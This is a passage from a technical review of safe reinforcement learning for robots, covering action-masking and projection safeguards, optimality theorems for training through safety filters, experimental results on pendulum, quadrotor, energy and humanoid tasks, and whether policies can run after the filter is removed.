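The braking robot's acceleration can range from −2 to 2, but only values up to 0.87 are safe. The centre of the safe range is −0.565. Above this centre, the safe range extends 1.435 and the full range 2.565, so the mask shrinks distances from the centre by a factor of 0.56. An output of 1.5 becomes 0.59. The gradient shrinks by the same factor but does not vanish, so training continues until the policy outputs 1.34, which the mask turns into 0.5, the ideal acceleration. The policy still needs the mask on the real robot, which would otherwise accelerate at 1.34.

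According to Walter and colleagues, the Jacobian of the ray mask has full rank wherever it exists, so the gradient loses no direction. They illustrate how the mask shrinks the gradient with a safe set and an action range that are spheres around the same centre, and conclude that only the gradient along the ray shrinks. That is true in the spherical coordinates they use, which measure sideways movement as an angle. In Cartesian coordinates, the mask scales the whole sphere down evenly, so the gradient shrinks equally in all directions.

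The mask needs a safe centre, and finding it in these experiments means solving another optimisation problem at every step. Walter and colleagues compared two ways of doing so. One fits a zonotope inside the safe set and uses the zonotope's centre. The other draws a line across the safe set from the point where projection would land and uses the midpoint. This second method works only for unsafe proposals, so it leaves safe ones unchanged. On the quadrotor, the first method gave a return of −251 and the second −432. Walter and colleagues conclude that a smooth safeguard seems to help learning more than one that rarely intervenes.

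### Three modifications

The first modification, *regularisation*, is the distance loss described above, with a weight k:

loss = task loss + k‖aₛ − a‖²

With boundary projection and a proposal of 1.5, the extra term has a slope of 1.26k and pulls the proposal down towards the limit of 0.87. Below that limit the term disappears, and the simulator's gradient leads the policy to 0.5. The ray mask also shifts safe actions, so its extra term never fully disappears and keeps pulling the policy towards the centre.

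The second is a *passthrough gradient* for the ray mask. The robot still executes the masked action, but training replaces the mask's Jacobian with the identity matrix, as if the safeguard had changed nothing. The gradient then keeps its full size and takes less time to compute. It points in the right direction if the best action is safe, but can mislead otherwise. Suppose that the safe accelerations form a square from −1 to 1 in two directions, and that the reward falls evenly in all directions from an unsafe optimum at (3, 0.9). The best safe action is (1, 0.9), but passthrough training heads for (1, 0.3), where the line from the centre to the optimum leaves the square.

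The third is a *hyperbolic* ray mask, which changes safe actions less and moves unsafe ones closer to the boundary:

ω = tanh(λ_a/λ_safe) / tanh(λ_all/λ_safe)

The table applies the three mappings to the braking robot. Brackets show the safeguard's slope, the factor by which it multiplies the gradient.

| Proposed acceleration | Boundary projection | Linear ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
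| 0.8 (safe) | 0.80 (1) | 0.20 (0.56) | 0.56 (0.48) |
| 1.5 (unsafe) | 0.87 (0) | 0.59 (0.56) | 0.79 (0.21) |
| 2.0 (unsafe) | 0.87 (0) | 0.87 (0.56) | 0.87 (0.11) |

The hyperbolic mask stays closer to the proposal than the linear one, but its gradient is weakest for the most unsafe proposals, which need the most correction. Walter and colleagues therefore also tested it with regularisation.

### Three algorithms on three tasks

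The experiments compared SHAC with PPO and SAC on three tasks. In the first, the policy balances a pendulum by setting a single torque. In the second, it controls the thrust and roll of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to hold its position. In the third, it runs a household's battery and heat pump to keep the electricity bill low and the rooms comfortable. The battery's charge and the room temperature have fixed limits, and recorded outdoor temperatures act as the disturbance.

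Walter and colleagues ran each setting with ten random seeds. They tuned the algorithms for training without a safeguard and did not retune them for training with one, so any effect on the comparison would put the safeguards at a disadvantage. The table gives average returns for the unmodified safeguards, and values closer to zero are better. The averages exclude runs that never converged, and brackets show how many of the ten these were.

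| Task | Algorithm | No safeguard | Boundary projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 (1) | −8 (2) | −8 |
| Pendulum | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| Pendulum | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Quadrotor | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| Quadrotor | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Energy | SHAC | −114,164 (1) | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| Energy | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
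| Energy | PPO | −2,739 (2) | −2,293 (3) | −339,006 |

Without a safeguard, SHAC was the best algorithm on the quadrotor and needed about 20,000 simulation steps, compared with about 80,000 for PPO and SAC. Safeguards reduced this lead. With boundary projection, SHAC and SAC scored about the same (−333 and −338), though SHAC needed fewer than half as many steps. On the energy task, SHAC did worst without a safeguard and did not match the best sampling algorithm with any safeguard. Walter and colleagues attribute this to noise in the task, which makes exact gradients less informative. Their hypothesis that analytic gradients give better policies from fewer steps under a safeguard holds for the two balancing tasks but not for the energy task.

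Both unmodified safeguards lowered SHAC's return on the quadrotor, from −157 to −333 with projection and to −251 with the ray mask. The best action in this task is usually safe, so a policy that starts outside the safe set needs the gradient that projection removes. On the pendulum the average return stayed at −8, but that average excludes two runs with projection that got stuck. Walter and colleagues attribute the stuck runs to projection removing the whole gradient when the action has only one component.

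With the ray mask, SHAC improved from −114,164 to −8,793 on the energy task. Walter and colleagues suggest that smaller gradients stabilized learning. If so, the mask helped mainly by making the updates smaller in a noisy task, rather than by making the actions safe.

The sampling algorithms' results varied more. PPO improved on both balancing tasks, where staying safe is almost the same as performing well. On the energy task, however, its return fell from −2,739 to −339,006 with the ray mask, which Walter and colleagues attribute to slower learning along the ray. A good policy was still possible with this mask, since SAC used it to achieve the best result of all on the task. SAC failed on the pendulum, though. With a safeguard, it was nearly optimal at the first evaluation and then deteriorated, probably because it relies on the probabilities of the actions it proposes, while the robot executed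 different ones.

### Results with the modified safeguards

Walter and colleagues report results for the modified safeguards mainly as learning curves for SHAC. With regularisation, boundary projection performed about as well as training without a safeguard. Regularisation also sped up learning with the ray mask on the quadrotor, but not to the level of training without a safeguard. The passthrough gradient closed that gap but made training less reliable. On its own, the hyperbolic mask led to clearly worse policies than projection on the balancing tasks, which surprised Walter and colleagues. With regularisation, it became the best safeguard on the quadrotor.

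The next table shows how many of ten SHAC runs never converged.

| Safeguard | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Projection | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection, regularised | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ray mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ray mask, regularised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ray mask, passthrough | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hyperbolic mask | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic mask, regularised | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ten runs per cell, a difference of one or two runs could be due to chance. Only the passthrough gradient version failed in all three tasks, in five of thirty runs overall. On the energy task, where some of the best actions are unsafe, the passthrough gradient can point in the wrong direction.

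Walter and colleagues claim in their abstract that safeguarded training is possible "without compromising performance". Their curves support this for the modified safeguards, if the engineer picks one that suits the task. Regularised projection matched unsafeguarded training on the balancing tasks, but the ray masks did better on the energy system. The later paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* supports regularisation more broadly, since the same distance term improved TD3 on all four of its tasks.

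### Computing time

Training with a safeguard can take longer even if it needs fewer simulation steps. Walter and colleagues timed 10,000 steps on the pendulum for each algorithm, with and without a safeguard. With boundary projection, PPO took 4.5 times as long, SAC 4.8 times and SHAC 5.1 times. With the ray mask, they took 8.1, 7.5 and 9.9 times as long, respectively. SHAC slows down the most because it also has to keep the whole calculation in memory and differentiate it.

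On the pendulum, the safeguards also increased the number of steps SHAC needed to reach a return of −8, from 12,800 to 23,360 with projection and 27,392 with the ray mask. Because each step took longer as well, SHAC needed roughly 9 times as much computing time with projection and 21 times as much with the ray mask. The pendulum is an extreme case because simulating it takes almost no computing time. With a slow simulator, the safeguard would account for a smaller share of each step. Walter and colleagues accept that safeguarding purely for efficiency is worthwhile only if the simulation is computationally demanding or the safe set provides a lot of information about the task.

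Part of the extra computing time comes from general-purpose software, which Walter and colleagues chose for convenience, and they expect custom solvers to be faster. The time also depends on the geometry. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, differentiating added the least time where the safeguard only had to check that a point lies in a set, and the most where it had to fit one set inside another for a system with several variables. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) trains controllers through layers based on control barrier functions and keeps hard guarantees, but still describes integrating such filters into training efficiently and reliably as a central challenge.

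### Evidence on the sim-to-real gap

Walter and colleagues show that engineers can keep the safeguard in place when training with analytic gradients, for which no provably safe method existed before. Engineers can therefore remove safeguard mismatch in this kind of training. The study does not measure the sim-to-real gap, because training and evaluation use the same simulated dynamics.

The experiment did not test a safeguard added only at deployment, so it is unclear how much of PPO's gain on the pendulum, from −596 to −10, came from training with the safeguard. The safe set contains the states from which a controller can keep the pendulum balanced, so a safeguard would help even a poorly trained policy. PPO's unsafeguarded policies might have scored far better than −596 if the safeguard had been switched on after training. The policies PPO trained with the safeguard must also have learned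 something, because SAC's return of −1,083 shows that a safeguard alone does not ensure a good return. Zhang and colleagues did isolate the effect of training through a filter, as described above, but they used PPO and a learned filter.

Differentiable simulators can also add to the dynamics mismatch. Many soften contact to get smooth gradients, so a simulated foot sinks slightly into the floor. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bundled Contact Gradients* that policies trained on such soft contact do not transfer to hardware, while realistic stiffness makes the gradients erratic. Their method keeps contact stiff and steadies the gradient by simulating several slightly shifted copies of the robot whenever a foot strikes the ground, then averaging them. The resulting policies ran on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training, as did one trained by Lu and Chen. Neither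 project used a safeguard, so progress on this part of the gap has come from better contact gradients.

A drone experiment shows how dynamics mismatch can affect safety when a policy flies close to its limits. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a quadrotor through a differentiable simulator to fly around cylindrical obstacles. They used no safeguard, arguing that violations in simulation have no physical consequences, and instead let the training algorithm adjust the weight of a safety penalty. The policy reached its goal in all 10,240 simulated test flights and collided in 0.44 per cent of them. In 5 per cent of the flights, however, the drone's centre came within 1.8 centimetres of an obstacle or entered it.

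This left little room for error. When Tan and colleagues moved the policy to a more detailed simulator, the average deepest intrusion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. A real drone flew eleven of the twelve legs of a circuit without collision, but entered a virtual obstacle by up to 8 centimetres on the other. They suggest enlarging the obstacles during training to cover such errors. A policy trained with a safeguard would need a similar margin if its best route also ran along the edge of the safe set.

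A safeguard's corrections can also depend on the simulator. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* describes a learned shield for a simulated four-legged robot, without a hard guarantee. The shield computes its correction with a simple formula, so it needs no solver. In one version, it differentiates through the simulator to find which way to move the action. If the robot's actual dynamics differ from the simulator's, the shield can push the action in the wrong direction. The main experiments therefore use a second version, which learns how each action affects safety from transitions recorded across randomised simulators. This version was more robust when test conditions differed from those in training, but all the tests were in simulation.

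## Whether safe training lowers the best achievable performance

A safeguard restricts what a policy can try during training, which could make the final policy worse than it needs to be. Interventions may cut off the exploration that would have led to a better manoeuvre. The learner never experiences a crash, so it gathers no data on what causes one. The safeguard may also be over-cautious and forbid safe actions, including the best ones. However, Oh and colleagues prove that training through a safeguard does not lower the return that a safe robot can ultimately reach, if the safeguard blocks only what it must.

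*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) warns that projecting a policy's actions onto a safe set generally doesn't guarantee optimality. The paper has been cited as one source of the belief that hard constraints hurt performance, but its warning applies to learners that ignore the projection during training, so it is a reason to train with the safeguard.

### The best safe policy and the perfect filter

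Oh and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. They add a *failure set* F of states that the robot must never enter, such as every state in which a drone touches a wall. The task is then to

maximise the expected return, subject to Pr(the robot never enters F) = 1

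In a *safety-critical Markov decision process*, a policy that crashes even once in a million runs does not count as a solution, however high its return.

Let Ω* be the largest robust control invariant set that avoids F. From any state outside Ω*, every policy has some chance of failing, so the safe action set A*(s) contains exactly the actions that are certain to keep the robot in Ω*.

A *perfect* filter g always outputs an action from A*(s), and it leaves a proposal unchanged if the proposal is already in A*(s). Oh and colleagues also call it least restrictive, because it intervenes only when the proposed action could take the robot out of Ω*. They prove three statements about training in an environment with such a filter:

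- The robot stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm proposes.
- An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments of this type also converges in the filtered one.
- A policy that comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment also comes within ε of the best safe return in the original one, provided that the same filter corrects its actions there.

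The theorem guarantees only the return of the best safe policy, which may be lower than that of the best policy overall. In the room with the partition, the guaranteed return is 4, for taking the detour, while flying through the forbidden gap would earn 10.

The policy needs no information about the filter and no penalty for corrections, but its training must include the results of those corrections. The theorem therefore does not support adding a filter only after training.

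### Why the optimum survives

The best safe return V satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which splits it into the next reward and everything that follows:

V(s) = max over a in A*(s) of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E averages over chance. In the filtered environment, the learner can propose any action, but the robot executes g(s, a):

V_g(s) = max over all a of [r(s, g(s, a)) + γ E V_g(s′)]

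As a varies over all possible actions, g(s, a) takes exactly the values in A*(s), because the filter outputs only actions in that set and leaves safe proposals unchanged. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same executed actions. For the braking robot, a perfect filter turns proposals between −2 and 2 m/s² into accelerations between −2 and 0.87 m/s², the same range a safe policy could choose from.

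The equation has only one solution, because inserting two different guesses for V on the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γ times as much as the guesses did, and repeating this brings any two guesses together. V and V_g are therefore equal in every state of Ω*. The policy's return is also the same whether one counts the filter as part of the environment or as part of the robot, because the robot visits the same states and earns the same rewards either way.

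*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proves a related equivalence between its two designs, but only for the safe action set the engineer supplies. The result applies to the best return of any safe policy only if that set is the largest safe set.

### What the theorem assumes

Ω* must contain at least one state, but this is not guaranteed. If wind gusts follow a bell curve, there is always a tiny probability of a gust stronger than any given limit, so there may be no state in which a drone is certain to be safe. For this reason, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) limit the safety claims in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* to a finite period. Provable safeguards avoid the problem by assuming a bound on the disturbance.

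Every run must also start inside Ω*, just as the safeguards described earlier need a verified starting state. The dynamics, reward and filter must stay the same over time, which rules out a filter that is still learning.

The convergence statement extends an existing guarantee, so the conditions of that guarantee still apply, including that the algorithm explores enough. The drone that never finds the detour fails this condition. Oh and colleagues give the example of tabular Q-learning, which has such a guarantee and stores a separate value for each state and action. Learning with large neural networks generally has no such guarantee.

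Action aliasing can also keep a policy from reaching an optimum that the filter allows, as in the earlier example of the drone near the wall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* therefore says that the equivalence of the optima offers limited practical guidance in continuous tasks, where algorithms rarely find an optimal policy. The theorem also does not cover how long training takes, a question Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

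Finally, the theorem assumes that training and deployment use the same environment and filter. It therefore covers safeguard mismatch but not dynamics mismatch. A filter perfect for the simulator may be too strict or too lenient for the real robot, because Ω* depends on the dynamics.

### The cost of an over-cautious safeguard

Engineers can rarely build a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues put the limit for exact computation at about six continuous state variables. A hard guarantee makes the task more difficult because it requires a conformant model, which usually includes behaviour that the robot never shows.

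Suppose disturbances to the braking robot's acceleration never exceed 0.1 m/s², so accelerations up to about 0.52 m/s² are safe. If the engineer can only establish a bound of 0.5 m/s², the safeguard requires braking of at least 0.98 m/s², and the robot can't use the safe actions in between.

Suppose the partition in the drone's room has another, wider gap that the drone can pass safely in 12 steps, for a return of 20 − 12 = 8. With a perfect filter, a well-trained policy achieves this return. A safeguard designed for stronger gusts than ever occur also blocks the wide gap, so the best remaining return is 4, from the detour. More training cannot recover the difference, because the safeguard prevents the drone from taking the better route.

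Yun and colleagues state this limit formally. If training finds the optimum, their policy is the best one that the safeguard can certify, and its return is at most that of the best safe policy. The two returns are equal if the safeguard certifies at least one of the best safe policies. A filter can therefore preserve the optimum even if it blocks some safe behavior, such as flying into a corner of the room that the drone has no reason to visit.

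A similar result holds for systems that tolerate a small, fixed probability of failure. The shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on an upper bound on the risk in each state. The closer this bound is to the true risk, the closer the achievable reward comes to the best that the risk limit allows.

The shape used to represent the safe set can also exclude safe actions. Walter and colleagues note this limitation of their zonotopes, which are centrally symmetric. If the safe actions form a triangle, for example, a centrally symmetric shape inside it can cover at most two thirds of its area.

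Zhang and colleagues measured how a poorly fitting filter affects performance on the point mass described earlier. They trained PPO with an exact barrier function and with a simplified one that treats the mass as able to change speed instantly.

| Filter in training and testing | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact barrier function | −219.40 | 100% |
| Simplified, gain 0.5 | −241.39 | 99.95% |
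| Simplified, gain 3 | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact filter, PPO came within 0.03 points of the best safe return, −219.37, which is consistent with the theorem. The simplified filter in effect caps the speed towards a limit at the gain times the remaining distance. Half a metre from the limit, a gain of 0.5 allows only 0.25 m/s, although the mass can brake at up to 1 m/s² and so could stop in time from 1 m/s. This caution lowered the return by 22 points, or 10 per cent. A gain of 3 allows 1.5 m/s at the same distance, which is too fast to stop in time. The higher return in the last row comes from leaving the permitted region.

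Eisele and colleagues reduce over-caution during training. Their method learns several models of the robot and treats regions where the models' predictions differ as uncertain. A learned filter has to keep the robot away from both failures and uncertain regions, so it is strict at first. As the robot collects data, the uncertain regions shrink and the next filter can permit more actions. In each state, the filter outputs a vector u that divides the action range into a permitted and a forbidden part. For a robot with one motor, the length of u is the forbidden share, so a length of 0.25 forbids a quarter of the range. Training rewards the filter for keeping the robot safe and applies a small penalty for a longer u.

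In simulations of a cart balancing a pole and a two-legged walker, this method reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established methods, and performed as well or better. It gives no hard guarantee. It also retrains the control policy from scratch for each new filter, which adds considerable training but lets the policy adapt to the filter it will run with.

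Changing the filter after training can lower performance more than over-caution itself does. A drone that learned to use the wide gap under a perfect filter would get stuck under a stricter one, as it would if the safeguard had been added late, and its return would be −50 instead of 4.

### Tests on Safety Gymnasium

The optimality statement is hard to test because nobody knows the best safe return in a realistic task. Oh and colleagues therefore compared filtered policies with other learned policies on Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The robot was a small car with two driven wheels and 40 or 72 sensor readings, depending on the task. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive along a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall.

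Two filters used the same learned fallback manoeuvre. The *rollout filter* worked like the backup-based safeguards described earlier. It simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback and required the car to slow safely almost to a stop. The *value filter* instead relied on a learned estimate of safety, which can be wrong.

The task policies used with both filters were trained with SAC. One baseline was SAC without a filter, where each run ended at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep expected violations below a set limit. Each method was trained with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

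The rollout filter allowed no violations in either task. The value filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filtered policies earned about the same return as plain SAC, while CPO earned much less within the step limit and caught up only with longer training. On Circle, the policy with the rollout filter learned fastest and earned clearly more than all the others, including CPO after extended training.

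The filter must have helped the search on Circle, because plain SAC could learn any policy that the filtered learner could, so its best possible return was at least as high. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed drives an unfiltered car into the wall, whereas the filter concentrates the data on useful driving. On Goal, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter helped less. In the drone experiments described earlier, training also needed fewer steps with a safeguard.

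These step counts exclude the two million steps used beforehand to train the filter's fallback policy, which is 20 times the limit for Goal. The count of zero violations covers only the later training of the task policy. The same filter works for any task with the same dynamics and failure set, so an engineer can train it once and use it for several tasks. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for the value filter and kept those with the best combination of return and safety, so its results reflect some tuning. The comparison with CPO is weaker than the one with SAC, because CPO used a network with 64 neurons per layer instead of 256.

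The experiments show that a good but imperfect filter can match the performance of ordinary training on these two tasks. They do not measure how close that performance is to the best safe policy's, although the point-mass experiment does so for a much simpler system.

### Learned filters in a competitive game

A filter could especially handicap a robot facing an opponent, who may learn to exploit the robot's caution. *Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to two-player games, such as the paper's contest between four-legged robots. It measures a policy's *exploitability*, the gap between the payoff under perfect play and the policy's payoff against the opponent that can hurt it most.

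With perfect filters for both players, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. A perfect filter leaves safe policies unchanged, so if a player could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game, the same switch would bring the same gain in the filtered game, contradicting the equilibrium. The result covers only opponents that also play safely.

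The robots in the experiments had 12 driven joints, far too many for an exact safety filter, so the filter instead learned from simulated games against an adversary that tried to force failures. During play, it searched the actions that a learned critic rated as safe for the one closest to the task policy's proposal, and switched to a learned fallback if it found none. The task policy then trained with this filter in place, against current and earlier opponents.

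In the symmetric game, the strongest opponent's win rate against the policy trained with the filter was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. For the baselines, with or without a filter added later, this margin was 54 to 75 points. These figures come from a fixed pool of opponents, so a specially trained opponent might find further weaknesses. The policy played 90.0 per cent of its symmetric games and 87.9 per cent of its attack-and-defence games without a violation, which falls far short of a hard guarantee.

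The robots also played the attack-and-defence game against a person, with ten trials per role for each method. Only the first policy in the table had a filter.

| Training | Attack: reached the line | Attack: safe | Defence: held the line | Defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the filter | 70% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Run ends at a violation | 50% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Fixed penalty | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
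| Budget, constrained updates | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Budget, adaptive penalty | 20% | 20% | 10% | 60% |

The person had to move faster on average against the filtered policy than against any other, so its results were not due to an easier opponent. However, in ten trials it led the next-best method by only two successful attacks and one successful defence. The trials also can't show how much of the benefit came from training with the filter and how much from using it during play.

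The policy in the fourth row defended without violations because it walked passively across the field and did not contest the attack. The way a training objective treats violations can thus make a policy uselessly cautious, even without a safeguard.

The theorem in *Turning Safety into Competence* does not extend to imperfect filters, and the paper leaves guarantees for them as an open question.

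### When no safe action exists

The method of Zhang and colleagues, called FAITH, also handles states outside Ω*, where a perfect filter is undefined. A safety critic Q estimates the worst harm that will follow an action even if the robot then does its best to avoid harm. Positive values mean a violation. A second network, the filter, learns to minimise

‖executed − proposed‖² + λ max(0, Q + δ)

where δ is a safety margin and λ the weight on safety discussed earlier. If the critic rates some actions as safe, a large λ leads the filter to the safe action closest to the proposal. If it rates none as safe, the same formula favours the action with the least predicted harm, so the robot needs no separate emergency controller.

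Zhang and colleagues use Oh and colleagues' theorem to show that their method would find the best safe policy if the filter were perfect and the policy search found the global optimum. They add that this is "not a guarantee for the deployed controller", because the learned filter is only an approximation. An unsafe action can look safe because the critic makes errors or because it discounts later harm.

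In one experiment, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints is pushed at the start of each run while standing near a protected area, which represents a person. Entering this area is the only violation, so falling over does not count as one.

| Controller | Safe runs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Conventional filter, strictest setting | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| FAITH | 85.45% | 80.0 |

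FAITH was the safest method, but it beat the conventional filter by less than one percentage point, and its return was 31 per cent lower. Zhang and colleagues explain that the robot gives up its balance and falls away from the protected area when it has no other way to stay out. In runs where every method failed, the robot intruded by an average of 0.153 metres with FAITH, 0.165 to 0.175 metres with the conventional filter, depending on its settings, and 0.253 metres without a filter.

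A real humanoid behaved similarly in demonstrations. It kept its balance after a light push and fell away from a stack of boxes after a strong one, but Zhang and colleagues report no safety statistics for these trials. In the simulated runs, strong pushes may make a violation unavoidable. Nobody has computed the highest return such a robot can achieve safely, so it is unclear how much of the lost return must be given up to protect the person and how much a better filter could recover.

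## Whether the safeguard can be removed after training

Most policies described so far that trained with a safeguard also kept it after training. Some engineers instead use the safeguard only during training and remove it before the robot starts work. The policy must then propose safe actions on its own, which researchers call *internalising* the constraint. Several policies have done this fairly well, mostly after training that heavily penalised the safeguard's corrections, but others failed as soon as the safeguard was gone. Removing the safeguard always ends the hard guarantee, because the proof covers the safeguard and not the policy.

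### Reasons for running without it

*CBF-RL* gives three reasons for running a humanoid robot without a filter. The robot has little onboard computing power, it must issue each command by a fixed deadline, and sensor noise makes its estimate of its own state inaccurate. The policy sets new joint targets 50 times a second, so a filter would have to finish within 20 milliseconds.

Recent filters meet that deadline. Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, ran a whole-body filter 50 times a second on a real Unitree G1, the type of humanoid used in *CBF-RL*. The learned filter of Zhang and colleagues ran at the same rate on a G1. It needs only one pass through a network, but it has no safety proof. In simpler simulated tasks, that single pass was 18 times faster than searching through 1,025 sampled actions.

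Sensor noise is a better reason to remove the filter, because a filter that misjudges the distance to an obstacle can approve an unsafe action. Mohnot and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using motion-capture cameras to locate the robot and the obstacle, but a robot in a home would not have them. Without the filter, the policy would still rely on the same noisy sensors. A policy trained with simulated noise can learn to keep a greater distance from obstacles, but a wider margin in the filter would have a similar effect.

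The case for removing the filter is strongest when it needs information that only the simulator has. For example, a filter in simulation can calculate how far the robot's foot is from the next step, which a robot that cannot see stairs is unable to do.

### How CBF-RL trains a policy to do without its filter

The filter in *CBF-RL* uses a *reduced model*, which describes the robot by a few quantities instead of all its joints. In the model for walking around obstacles, the robot has only a position q on the floor and can reach any velocity v instantly. The safety margin h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, minus the radii of the robot and the obstacle.

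The barrier condition then gives a single linear inequality for the velocity, so the closest permitted velocity has an explicit formula and the filter needs no solver:

v_safe = v if ∇h·v ≥ −αh, otherwise v − (∇h·v + αh) ∇h/‖∇h‖²

Here ∇h is the direction in which the margin grows fastest, and α sets how quickly the margin may shrink. If the margin is 0.5 metres and α is 1 per second, the robot may approach the obstacle at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.8 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter lowers the speed towards the obstacle to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The filter needs so little computation that saving computing power is hardly a reason to remove it.

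Training also adds a safety reward, which is zero for safe proposals and negative for unsafe ones:

r = min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

The first part measures how far the proposal breaks the condition, and the rest measures how much the filter changed it. With σ = 0.5, the proposal above loses about 0.3 points for each. The navigation task described below multiplies the safety reward by 100, raising the total loss to about 60 points. Moving straight towards the goal at full speed earns only 20 points per step, so proposing an unsafe shortcut loses more reward than it gains.

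The barrier condition applies to continuous motion, whereas a simulator advances in steps of length Δt. *CBF-RL* therefore includes a proof that the margin after k steps satisfies

h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h(q₀) − μ/(αΔt)

where μ is the largest error that comes from treating h as linear during one step. Because of the last term, the margin can drop slightly below zero. For example, suppose a robot moving at up to 1 m/s must stay within 1 metre of a point, with h = 1 − x² − y², α = 1 and steps of 0.01 seconds. The bound then allows it to stray about 5 millimetres too far. Halving the step halves this distance.

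The bound justifies using the fast formula in simulation, but it applies only while the filter is running, so it gives no guarantee for the policy after the filter is removed. It also assumes that the robot stays within a bounded region and follows the reduced model exactly, which a walking humanoid cannot do because it cannot change its velocity instantly. Finally, the proof requires a smooth margin, but the distance to the nearest obstacle has a kink wherever two obstacles are equally close.

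### Navigation, stairs and dodgeball

The navigation task in *CBF-RL* places a simulated robot in a square area with random obstacles and a random goal. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal in 1,000 test environments.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
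| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

Removing the filter from the policy trained with both parts raised the number of failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000. When the filter was removed from the policy trained with the filter alone, that policy did worse than the one that had never had a filter.

Most of the internalised safety came from the reward. Training with the reward alone gave a success rate only 0.8 percentage points lower than training with both the reward and the filter, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter contributed more when random disturbances altered the robot's velocity. With these disturbances, the policy trained with both succeeded in 91.7 per cent of tests run without a filter, compared with 87.6 per cent for the policy trained with the reward alone.

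A real Unitree G1 then ran policies from simulation without a filter or further training. It used its camera to locate obstacles and steered around them even when the velocity command would have taken it into them. It also climbed 14-centimetre steps made of wooden pallets without seeing them, relying on sensing its own movements. In another test, it climbed up and down 30-centimetre steps, but it caught its feet and stumbled on them when it ran a policy trained without the barrier terms. *CBF-RL* gives no success rates for these trials, so they show that the behaviour can carry over to a real robot but not how reliably.

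A later project from the same laboratory did measure reliability. In *PAC-MAN*, Yang, Li and Ames (2026) trained a G1 to dodge balls that reach it in about 0.6 seconds. The real robot used a fixed camera on its head and ran without a filter. It dodged the ball and stayed upright on 95 per cent of throws.

The camera limited how much safe behaviour the policy could learn, because a policy can't learn different responses to threats that look the same to its sensors. In simulation, Yang and colleagues compared a simple barrier reward with a stronger one that also accounts for how each joint moves the threatened body part. The stronger barrier worked best when the policy received the ball's exact position. It performed worse with only the fixed camera and no filter, but recovered when the camera tracked the ball or when a filter with exact ball data stayed on. Yang and colleagues therefore used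 the simple barrier to train the policy for the real robot.

### Why a policy can come to depend on the safeguard

Training through a safeguard does not by itself teach a policy to propose safe actions, because of action aliasing. For example, a policy for the braking robot that always proposes 2 m/s² can be optimal during training, yet make the robot hit the person once the safeguard is removed.

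*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) states that a shield may be discarded once the learner has found an optimal policy. This is reasonable if the shield limits which actions the policy can choose and the engineer stores the chosen action for every state. It is not reasonable for a safeguard that corrects actions after the policy proposes them, because the stored proposals may be unsafe.

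With a correction penalty, however, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that an optimal policy would never propose an action that needs correcting, so in theory the safeguard would never intervene. Training rarely reaches that optimum, and their simulated drone flights show how far trained policies can fall short of it. They flew each policy below with the safeguard on and then off.

| Training | Return with safeguard on | Return with safeguard off |
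|---|---|---|
| Plain | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Violation penalty, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Safeguard, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Safeguard, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Safeguard, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Safeguard, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy trained at α = 1 had the highest return with the safeguard on, but lost 85 per cent of that return when the safeguard was off. For the policy trained at α = 10, turning the safeguard off did not change the average return, but the spread rose from 14 to 50. Since no flight can score more than 250, some of these flights must have scored far below the average.

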